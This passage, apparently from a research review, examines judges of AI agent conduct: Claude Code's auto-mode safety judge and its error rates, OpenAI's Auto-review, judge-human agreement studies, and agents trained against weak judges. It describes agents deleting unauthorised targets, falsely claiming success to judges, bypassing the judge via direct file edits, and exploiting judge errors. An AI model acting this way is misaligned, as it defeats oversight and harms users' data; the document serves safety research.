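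The program records the state of the workspace after every tool call, so the agent cannot escape the penalty by undoing a forbidden change later. The penalty for skipping an inspection is much smaller. If a task has four procedural requirements, missing one lowers P by a quarter and the reward by about 0.09.

After GRPO training, Qwen3.8-27B's weighted success rate rose from 51.5% to 80.7%. A run counted as a success only if both the lesson content and the changes to the workspace were acceptable. Runs with forbidden side effects fell from 84 to 18 out of 180. The content was acceptable in 93.9% of judged runs both before and after training, so almost all of the improvement was in conduct, and a judge that read only the lessons would have found little to correct.

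The agent learned to leave the learner profile alone more easily than it learned to change it carefully. On tasks that asked only for an explanation, where it should not touch the profile, successes rose from 13 out of 30 to all 30. On diagnostic tasks, where it had to read the student's history and then update the right records, successes stayed at 12 out of 30. In one of these diagnostic runs, the trained agent updated the profile without looking at the history first. On each of two small groups of tasks that asked for specific edits, successes fell from 6 out of 6 to 4 out of 6.

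Wang and colleagues suggest that using a single advantage for the whole run is partly responsible. It can quickly discourage all edits, but it is slower to distinguish edits that follow an inspection from those that do not. The same difficulty would arise in the database clean-up, where leaving everything alone means failing the task. The agent did learn some procedures that lead to a change, improving from 0 to 16 successes out of 21 on planning tasks, most of which required it to ask for missing details before saving a plan.

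They did not train with parts of the reward removed, so it is unclear how much the procedural score contributed compared with the penalty for serious violations. The test tasks were new but used the same tools and 11 categories as the training tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar systems.

In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) taught agents similar habits by imitation, without a reward. Every tool in their simulated office has a label for its effect, such as reading, changing or irreversibly altering data. A program uses the labels to check three rules: the agent must read data before changing it, get confirmation before an irreversible action, and avoid repeating an action that would create a duplicate. Because of the labels, they did not have to write separate checks for each task.

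Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 irreversible changes without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training on correct runs, it broke none of the three rules on new tasks of the same kinds. The habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to an online shop with unfamiliar tools, because the model had linked it to the names of the office tools. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Kovalenko and Redchych also trained the model on pairs of right and wrong actions, but this worked no better than more training on correct runs. Their pairs were fixed in advance, whereas GPT-4o compared fresh runs throughout training.

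Imitation could still supply the first examples of backups that GRPO needs. The developer could then reward backups across many tools, so that the agent does not limit the habit to a few familiar commands.

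## Claude Code's auto mode as a test of model judgement on reckless actions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a second model checks risky actions before they happen and blocks those that seem dangerous and unauthorised. This judge runs while people use the agent, and Anthropic does not describe it as a source of training rewards. It is relevant to conduct rewards because Anthropic has published how often the judge is right about careless actions that agents attempted in real work, which training experiments on simulated tasks cannot show.

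New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

### How the judge decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains the design. The agent can always read and search files without the judge's approval. It can also edit files inside the project without that approval, because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions go to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

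The judge works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. The action goes ahead unless the answer is yes, in which case the judge reads the same material again and reasons in writing before making the final decision. This avoids generating written reasoning for every action. When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user.

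More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover irreversible destruction, weakened security, untrusted code or recipients, and changes that skip review or affect other people. An action that matches a rule can still go ahead if the user authorised it, but the judge must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's message has to describe the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a forced push, but "clean up the repo" does not. Users cannot authorise some actions at all in this mode, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

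In one example from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The judge should block this because the job could belong to someone else. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same kind of mistake with the virtual machines.

The rules concern danger and authorisation, so they cover only part of a conduct rubric. If a user names the exact rows to delete and the agent deletes them without a backup, auto mode will probably allow it. Its error rates are therefore evidence of how well a model judges two criteria in the clean-up rubric, limited scope and acting outside the request, but they provide very little evidence of whether it can tell when a backup is necessary.

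### Why the judge does not read the agent's explanations

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to make a bad decision. For example, an agent that has picked the wrong job may well write that the job is definitely its own. Claude Code also removes tool outputs, mainly because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions.

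Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs to the judge's input made it worse on a test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. It does not report a test that added the tool outputs without the agent's messages, so it is unclear which of the two made the judge worse. A judge that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

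OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, although it rarely does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Auto mode's judge caught 83% of real ones. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise, so these figures do not show which design is better.

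Anthropic's choice to withhold the agent's reasoning from auto mode's judge is compatible with OpenAI's finding that monitors do better when they can read it, because the two models have different tasks. A monitor has to detect misbehaviour, which the reasoning may reveal. Auto mode's judge mostly has to decide whether the user agreed to something, and the agent's own account is a poor source for that.

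### Error rates on real actions

Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, each of which an employee had refused or a later review had flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | Overeager actions allowed (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

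The false positive rate is fairly precise. It corresponds to about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, although dangerous actions are so rare in ordinary use that false alarms may still outnumber correct blocks. The false negative rate is much less certain. If the judge missed 9 of the 52 actions, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.196 \pm 0.102$$

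where p̂ is 9/52, n is 52 and z is 1.96. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even this is approximate. The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The test set may also make the judge look better than it is. It contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the ones people missed may be harder for a model to detect too. Anthropic used these same cases to tune the first stage and to choose the judge's input, so performance on new cases could be worse.

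Anthropic's account of the misses suggests that they are systematic. If the judge's errors were random, J, the gap between its acceptance rates for good and bad actions, would be about 0.83 (0.70 to 0.90 across the interval), and even 0.70 would be good enough for training.

### Loose requests taken as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the forced push or deletion as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), which does not mention a forced push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated this as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

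This account may rest on very few cases, because "most" could mean as few as five if the misses came from the 52-case test. But Anthropic gave a similar warning at launch. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it said that risky actions may get through when, for example, a request is ambiguous or information about the user's environment is missing.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale branches. Each task had authorised and unauthorised targets with similar names. The ticket number, owner and environment in the request determined which targets the agent was allowed to change.

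The judge allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it evaluated (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). Another 51 unsafe actions bypassed the judge because the agent changed files inside the project directly, which raised the overall miss rate to 81.0%. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates cannot be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks concentrate on borderline cases that are less common in ordinary work.

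On these tasks, J is 0.681 − 0.703, or about −0.02, which is no better than chance. If a developer used the same verdicts as rewards for similar tasks, they would not usefully guide training. The judge fails partly because it is not given the output that shows who owns each job, so it often cannot check whether a target is authorised.

The judge missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the widest range, although the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. Ji and colleagues suspect that the judge treats broad commands as suspicious without checking whether each target is authorised. A conduct judge that did the same would give full marks for limited scope to an agent that deleted a single wrong item.

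The judge was also stricter in production environments, where it blocked 34.8% of safe actions, compared with 9.2% in low-risk environments. It still missed 74.7% of unsafe actions in production. Telling a judge to be more careful when the stakes are high may therefore add many false alarms without solving the problem of consent.

### The comparison with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared its judge with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

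The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The judge blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases in which the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

The judge and the testers made the same decision only 23% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.02. A judge that approved every command would have agreed with the testers 86% of the time, but it would have missed every command they rejected.

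Agreement with an inattentive person is therefore a poor standard for a judge. A judge trained to predict people's clicks on permission prompts would mostly learn to approve. The same problem affects a figure that Trębacz and colleagues report for OpenAI's Auto-review, which approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This is useful evidence that the reviewer rarely interrupts work, but it does not show that the approvals were right.

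The testers became less attentive as they worked. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed flat. In real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. This difference suggests that people examine a plan more closely than a command late in a long session, though the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Human labels for a conduct judge should therefore come from people with enough time to read the whole run.

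The study's testers worked in an artificial setting with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, although not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had a commercial reason to want a good result. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the judge is better than constant confirmation requests but points out that it still lets through 11% of the commands.

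The comparison also contained no harmless commands, so a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the judge rarely had to decide whether the user had consented to them. This may be why it did slightly better here than on the 52 overeager actions, although the difference is within the margin of error.

### Flagged sessions graded on two scales

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

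Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says manual sessions did worse at every severity level it tested.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which include serious unrequested harm. If the systems flag 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. Auto mode sessions could plausibly attract more minor flags because they tend to run longer without interruption.

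Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems. A person did not necessarily approve every command in a manual session, because by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands skip the prompt. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or the error rate of the model that graded them, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

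The two scales are still useful for conduct rewards because auto mode's judge often recognizes how dangerous an action is but misjudges whether the user consented to it, and a single overall score would hide this.

### Evidence that a training judge would need

Without the agent's messages and the tool outputs, a judge has little evidence that the agent inspected anything. In the database clean-up, Run A counts the matching accounts, finds 212 and deletes them. Another run could send the same commands, get a count of 3,000 and delete them anyway. A judge that reads only commands has to give both runs the same mark for inspection. The outputs would show the different counts, and the agent's messages would often show whether it had considered the count before deleting the accounts.

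Such a judge also has trouble applying the criterion for needless confirmation, because the agent's question is usually in the hidden text. If the user replies "yes, go ahead", the judge's input includes that reply but not the question it answers.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing a command's effects helps a judge. In each of its 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The paper's system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the judge a short report of what changed. Caper then keeps or undoes the changes.

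| What the judge read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Seeing the dialogue led the judge to stop more of the harm, but also more of the harmless commands. The judge could tell harmful commands from harmless ones only when it saw the observed effects. When it had those effects, it did best without the dialogue, with 1 harmed task compared with 8 when the dialogue was included. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so this difference may be partly chance, but it fits Anthropic's view that the agent's account can mislead a judge.

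When auto mode itself was run on these tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's model, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing Claude Code's built-in judge with Caper, with the same model making the decisions, cut harm to 6.9%. But the report does not make up for a weak judge. With the report, a less capable model blocked far fewer safe twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The hidden damage in these tasks always goes beyond the request, so the tasks hardly test how well a judge handles consent.

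This evidence is easier to provide in training than in use. Auto mode decides before a command runs, whereas a training judge reads the run afterwards, when software has already recorded the outputs and changes. Hostile instructions are also less of a concern in training if the developer built the environment. Anthropic has begun to give auto mode's judge more evidence too. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the judge now receives the current Git status, which shows what could be lost.

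A developer could therefore show the judge the outputs while hiding the agent's messages. The agent could still influence the judge by printing "backup verified" with a command or putting a reassuring comment in a script.

Another reason to hide the agent's private reasoning is that rewards based on it could change what the agent writes there, making it less useful for monitoring. OpenAI graded reasoning during training by mistake and concluded that substantial effects on monitoring were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found most of the evidence reassuring.

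False alarms would also have different consequences in training than in use, where a wrong block usually makes the agent retry once. A hard floor might fail a training run whenever the judge flagged any action. Assuming independent errors, a false positive rate of 0.4% per action would then cause about 5% of careful runs with 13 judged actions to fail, and 18% of those with 50. With the first stage alone, more than two-thirds of careful runs with 13 judged actions would fail.

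The problem of consent is easier to avoid in training, at least for tasks the developer writes. Ji and colleagues had a list of authorised targets for every request, and a developer could give the judge a similar list, such as the 212 accounts in the clean-up. For tasks taken from real users' sessions, somebody first has to decide what a request like "clean up the PR" allowed. Leaving out ambiguous requests would make judging more accurate, but the agent would get no practice in recognising when to ask.

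## How far model judges of agent trajectories agree with people

Before using a judge in training, a developer can have people label a sample of runs and compare their labels with the judge's. How good the judge looks depends heavily on the measure of agreement and on how common bad conduct is in the sample.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose engineers read 100 runs and find 10 of them careless. A judge reads the same runs:

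| | People: careless | People: careful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 6 | 2 |
| Judge passes the run | 4 | 88 |

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which both give the same verdict, here 94%. But a judge that passed every run without reading it would reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with pₑ, the agreement expected if the judge and the people gave their verdicts independently at the same overall rates. Here pₑ is 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.836, so

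$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.63$$

The judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

Precision (P) is the share of flagged runs that are careless (6/8, or 75%). Recall (R) is the share of careless runs that the judge flags (6/10, or 60%), which is 100% minus the false negative rate. Many studies combine the two in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 67% here. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on careless runs (60%) and careful runs (98%), which is 79% here.

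When bad conduct is rare, a smaller share of a judge's flags can be correct, even if its error rates stay the same. Auto mode's judge missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were bad, a judge with those error rates would flag 830 of the 1,000 bad actions in every million, and 3,996 of the 999,000 good ones. Only about one in six of its flags would be correct.

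| | Half of actions are bad | One in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 91.3% | 99.6% |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Precision | 99.5% | 17.2% |
| Recall | 83% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.3% | 91.3% |

Raw agreement is higher in the second column, although most of the flags there are wrong. A judge that never flagged anything would score even higher on raw agreement, at 99.9%.

In a conduct reward, the judge's precision depends on how often runs are careless. Careless runs may be common early in training, but they become rarer as the agent improves, so precision falls.

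Wang and Gao (2026) compared five judges on 5,219 recorded runs from four collections in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*. On the largest collection, which tests whether agents carry sensitive data from one system to another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts matched the labels 92.9% of the time, but it caught only 19 of the 180 unsafe runs it judged. Passing every run would have given 92.4% agreement, and the judge's kappa works out at about 0.17.

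DeepSeek-V4-Pro also failed to return a valid verdict on 1,234 runs in that collection. Half of these were unsafe, compared with 8% of the runs it judged. A training system that treated a missing verdict as a pass would have let through 617 more unsafe runs.

### Task success and visible facts

Most comparisons between model judges and people concern whether the agent completed its task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four models on web tasks, such as shopping and using office software. Six experts labelled the runs after reviewing the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. A second expert also labelled one subset, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

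None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. When GPT-4o, the best of them, labelled a run successful, the experts agreed in 69.8% of cases. The benchmarks' own scripts were more precise, at 83.8%, but identified only 55.9% of the successful runs, compared with 83.1% for GPT-4o. The scripts rejected some correct answers because of how the answers were worded.

Later studies with newer judges report closer agreement with people. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had judges check one rubric criterion at a time, as a conduct judge would. *iPrefBench* (2026) did the same for agents that operate phones, and *ClawTrack* (2026) scored individual turns on four aspects of how the agent worked. The table also includes Ding's comparison with expert rankings.

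| Study | What people labelled | Sample and annotators | Agreement among people | Judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Task success | 1,302 runs, 6 experts | 89.3% on one subset | Precision 69.8% (best judge) |
| Peng and colleagues | Single criteria, coding runs | 843 criteria, two groups | 90.4%, kappa 0.81 (including research reports) | Balanced accuracy 89.4% (best judge) |
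| *iPrefBench* | Single criteria, phone runs | 100 runs, one annotator each | Not measurable | 95.7%, kappa 0.89 |
| *ClawTrack* | Four aspects of each turn | 50 turns, 3 professionals | Kappa 0.87 | Kappa 0.85 |
| Ding | Quality of web runs | 300 pairs, 3 experts | Kappa above 0.82 | Correlation 0.79 |

The rows use different measures, so they do not form a ranking.

Peng and colleagues' result is the most relevant to rubric rewards. Their best judge on coding runs, GPT-5.4, had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, close to the human annotators, who scored 90.5% against the final labels. The human figure may be slightly high, because the final labels came from the same annotators' work after a recheck of disputed cases. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy corresponds to a J of about 0.79, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. But the choice of judge matters a lot. On criteria about tool use,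 Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 72.1%, which gives a J of 0.44.

Judges do best on facts visible in the record. In *iOSWorld* (2026), where four people graded phone runs, the judge made no errors on whether the agent had tapped or swiped as required, but had an error rate of 13% to 16% on criteria such as whether it had summarised something correctly. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and three annotators agreed about 94.2% of the time (kappa 0.93) on the type of each action and the stage at which a run failed. A good judge can therefore probably tell whether an agent ran a backup command, but whether the situation called for one is a different kind of question. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on subjective preference before they began.

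### Harm and side effects

Model judges have rated the safety of agents since at least ToolEmu, a 2023 test in which language models also simulated the tools. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) reused its 144 cases, which involve harmless but incomplete instructions in settings such as banking and health records. They found that telling agents when to quit raised safety by an average of 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Qwen3-32B, one of the 12 models under test, also supplied the ratings. Agreement with people has to be measured again whenever the judge changes, so any figure for ToolEmu's original judge is weak evidence of how closely these ratings match people's.

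*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,293 agent records with human labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Its system selects about a tenth of a dataset as representative cases and has the judge explain the correct label for each. Before the judge labels a new case, the system shows it the most similar of these explained cases. On R-Judge, an older set of labelled records, the system reached an F1 score of 96.3%, and Luo and colleagues claim that it matches human experts.

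That result may not carry over to long runs on real systems. The explained cases came from the same dataset as the test cases, and Wang and Gao found that half of the records in R-Judge have three steps or fewer. One of the judges they tested, GLM-5.2, scored 93.4% on R-Judge without being given similar cases.

The highest F1 score on the data-transfer runs was 61.1%, from JEV, a model that picks answers from fixed lists without writing out its reasoning. JEV scored 88.5% on R-Judge, but slightly more than half of R-Judge's records are unsafe, compared with 22% of the data-transfer runs. With the same error rates, that difference alone would have lowered JEV's score to about 80%. The rest of the drop suggests that the runs were harder to judge or their labels less clear. Wang and Gao revised the labels for two of the four collections themselves and recommend independently reviewed labels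 for future work.

Their definition of risk also leaves out much of what a conduct rubric would cover. On their 1-to-5 scale, only scores of 3 or more count as unsafe. A score of 2 includes "optional-best-practice" concerns without realistic material harm. A judge could give a 2 to a deletion without a backup if nothing went wrong, and the run would count as safe. Even perfect agreement with such labels would not show that a judge can recognise carelessness.

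Lù and colleagues asked experts a question closer to blast radius, whether an agent took unnecessary actions that might have side effects, such as buying several products when the user had asked for one. The published recall figures are consistent with 72 such runs among the 1,106 in the test set, or 6.5%. GPT-4o caught 66 of them but flagged roughly 860 runs in total, so its precision was 7.7%, compared with 6.5% for flagging every run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest precision, at 14.1%, but caught only 32 of the 72. Its kappa works out to about 0.13.

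These judges date from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. Their instructions also did not define "side effect", and Lù and colleagues report agreement among the experts only for success, so the experts might have disagreed about side effects too. The same judges were still good at detecting agents that repeated themselves without making progress, with precision of about 80% and recall above 90% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, whereas recognising an unnecessary action requires knowing what the task needed.

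### Little direct evidence on careful conduct

None of these studies appears to have asked people whether an agent should have inspected the state first, made a backup or tested a change on a copy. A few come close to parts of the conduct rubric:

- *ClawTrack* includes "result verification", meaning whether the agent checked its work. The judge's scores correlated at 0.886 with the human average, compared with 0.912 over all four aspects. *ClawTrack* attributes the difference to the subjectivity of what counts as sufficient checking. With only 50 turns, the margin of error runs from about 0.81 to 0.93, so the difference could be chance.
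- *iPrefBench* measures whether an agent asked the user for information it needed. The judge agreed with people 95.2% of the time (kappa 0.90), and 93.9% of the time (kappa 0.82) on the number of extra requests. The test specified in advance which information the agent had to ask for, so the judge did not have to decide when a question was necessary.
- *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), on coding agents that overstep their limits, reports strong agreement on a criterion called "environment integrity". Three annotators labelled 200 instances, with a majority vote deciding each label.

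Agreement between model judges and people on careful conduct must therefore be inferred from these related results. It is likely to be high on whether an agent took a precaution and lower on whether the precaution was adequate or necessary.

A direct study could be small. Engineers could label 300 runs, half of them careless, recording separately whether the agent took each precaution and whether the situation called for it. With 150 careless runs, a miss rate of 17% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, much smaller than the margin for auto mode's figure, which is based on 52 overeager actions. The developer would then have to recalculate precision for the share of careless runs expected in training.

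### Where judges go wrong

Some errors occur when the judge accepts an agent's false claims about what it did. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter but then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the statement.

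Judges also let a good overall impression decide a specific criterion. Peng and colleagues describe an agent that rightly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed a confidential instruction while explaining the refusal. The criterion covered only whether the agent had kept the instruction private, but the judge passed the agent because the refusal was correct. To limit this problem, *ClawTrack* tells both judges and people to score each aspect independently.

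Long runs are harder to judge because the evidence is scattered. According to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, judges struggle to decide whether an agent followed its instructions because they have to track every action through a long log and work out the combined effect. A judge assessing whether an agent limited the scope of its actions faces the same difficulty when the agent makes many small deletions. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) adds that in runs of hundreds of steps, the meaning of a step depends on the steps that led to it.

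The effect of length itself is less clear. JEV's F1 score was 85.2% on runs of five to eight steps and 57.5% on runs of more than 16. But nearly all the long runs came from the data-transfer collection, which was difficult for other reasons. Without that collection, JEV scored 70.0% on the longest runs, but only 57 of them remained. Peng and colleagues' best scores were also lower for coding runs (89.4%) than for research reports (94.7%). The coding runs are longer, averaging 49,400 tokens compared with 7,100 for the reports, but the criteria also differ.

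Other errors come from missing knowledge of the environment. Ding examined 50 web runs on which his system and the experts clearly disagreed. In 32% of them, the judge gave too much credit for partial completion. In 28%, it did not know a convention of the website, such as the date format, and in 24% the tool output was unclear. In the remaining 16%, the expert was wrong or the case was ambiguous. A conduct judge might similarly not know that a company takes no nightly backups of a particular server.

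Comparing a model judge with people can miss errors caused by missing information. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave three experts exactly the information that its judge received, including the changes to the database. This is a fair test of how well the judge reads the evidence. But if nothing in the record shows that a database is live, the experts and the judge may all wrongly agree that no backup was needed. Having a second group of engineers who know the system rate the same trajectories would show how often this happens.

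Unclear authorisation caused most of the auto-mode misses that Anthropic examined. Wang and Gao ask the judge about authorisation and intrinsic safety separately, and let it answer that authorisation is unknown. A developer could send those cases to a person instead of forcing the judge to decide.

### Whether detailed rubrics raise agreement

Ding's experiments suggest that a rubric helps if it fits the task. On web tasks, the judge's correlation with expert rankings was 0.79 with task-specific criteria, 0.65 with a template for the domain, and 0.51 with a generic rubric. The judge without a rubric did better than 0.51, so the generic rubric may have been worse than none. Agreement peaked at five criteria, and with more, the criteria began to overlap.

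Task-specific criteria also made the judge more consistent. Across three repeated evaluations of the web runs, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when all the ratings match, was 0.85 with the full system and 0.69 without a rubric. Ding recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 before using a judge. However, a judge that always accepts an untested dump as a verified backup would be perfectly consistent, so a judge that meets this threshold still needs to be checked against human labels.

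How a developer applies the rubric also matters. Peng and colleagues found that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Checking several criteria in one call is more efficient but less accurate. A majority vote over repeated verdicts improves reliability, with diminishing returns. Voting can remove random errors, but not those the judge makes every time.

None of these tests used criteria about care. More detail will probably help most where it gives the judge a fact it lacks, such as "this table has no other copy". It may help less with consent, where Anthropic tried new wordings for auto mode's judge and found none better overall.

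### When experienced engineers disagree

Human labels can be an unreliable standard. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, argues that annotators get exhausted and make mistakes when they read a long run and apply a rubric of several pages. In its informal trials, a model judge seemed to agree with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another. Labels can get much worse when people have little time, as with the inattentive testers in Anthropic's permission study.

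If disagreements are careless mistakes, more labels will fix them. Suppose two people agree 90.4% of the time, as Peng and colleagues' groups did, and that their errors are independent and equally common. Each is then right with probability q, where

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.904 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.95$$

If two people are each right 95% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with either of them only 95% of the time. On a harder question, where two people agree 75% of the time, each would be right about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of three people would be right about 94% of the time.

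But engineers can also disagree about a backup without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a backup takes one minute and losing the table would mean 100 hours of extra work. An engineer who puts the risk of loss at 1 in 5,000 expects the backup to save 1.2 minutes on average and would make it. A colleague who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 expects it to save 0.6 minutes and would skip it. Neither can have seen enough accidents to know which estimate is right, and a majority vote would only select the more common one.

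Engineers who know the system are the best judges of whether anyone could recreate the data, how long that would take and what a backup would cost. Tests on altered copies of the database can improve their estimates. But whoever would bear the loss, usually the owner of the data, should decide how much risk is acceptable. A hospital may want a backup that a two-person company would skip, and a rubric can include this difference as a condition. If the owner has expressed no preference, there is a good case for siding with the more cautious engineer when the loss would be permanent and the backup is cheap.

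Researchers have handled disputed labels in several ways. Lù and colleagues' experts discussed each case until they agreed. *OSWorld-Pro* compares annotators' labels with labels a reviewer wrote before seeing theirs, which measures disagreement before discussion removes it. Luo and colleagues mark borderline records as ambiguous and label them under both a strict and a lenient standard. Using two standards would suit conduct, because a developer could see whether a judge is making mistakes or just applying a stricter standard than some of the engineers.

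In training, a developer might want to give a disputed precaution, such as making a backup, less weight, for example two-thirds of the points if two of three engineers consider it necessary. GRPO would cancel this reduction whenever the backup was the only difference between the runs in a group, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It would be safer to leave the criterion out of the score for that task. The agent would then learn nothing from that task about whether to make a backup, but it would not be penalised for a choice that some experienced engineers would have made.

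## What agents learn when they are trained against a judge

The agreement figures so far come from runs that no judge had influenced. An agent trained against a judge produces more of the careless runs that the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge's error rate can rise even though the judge has not changed.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric, and sampling 16 answers per question. They trained the model twice in each field, changing only the judge, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored answers against the same rubrics but did not affect the reward.

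The weak judge did not look especially bad beforehand. On a separate set of answers with labels from medical experts, its F1 score (averaged over passes and fails) was 76.3, compared with 80.2 for the strong judge. The three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Training made the difference between the two judges much larger:

| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
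|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
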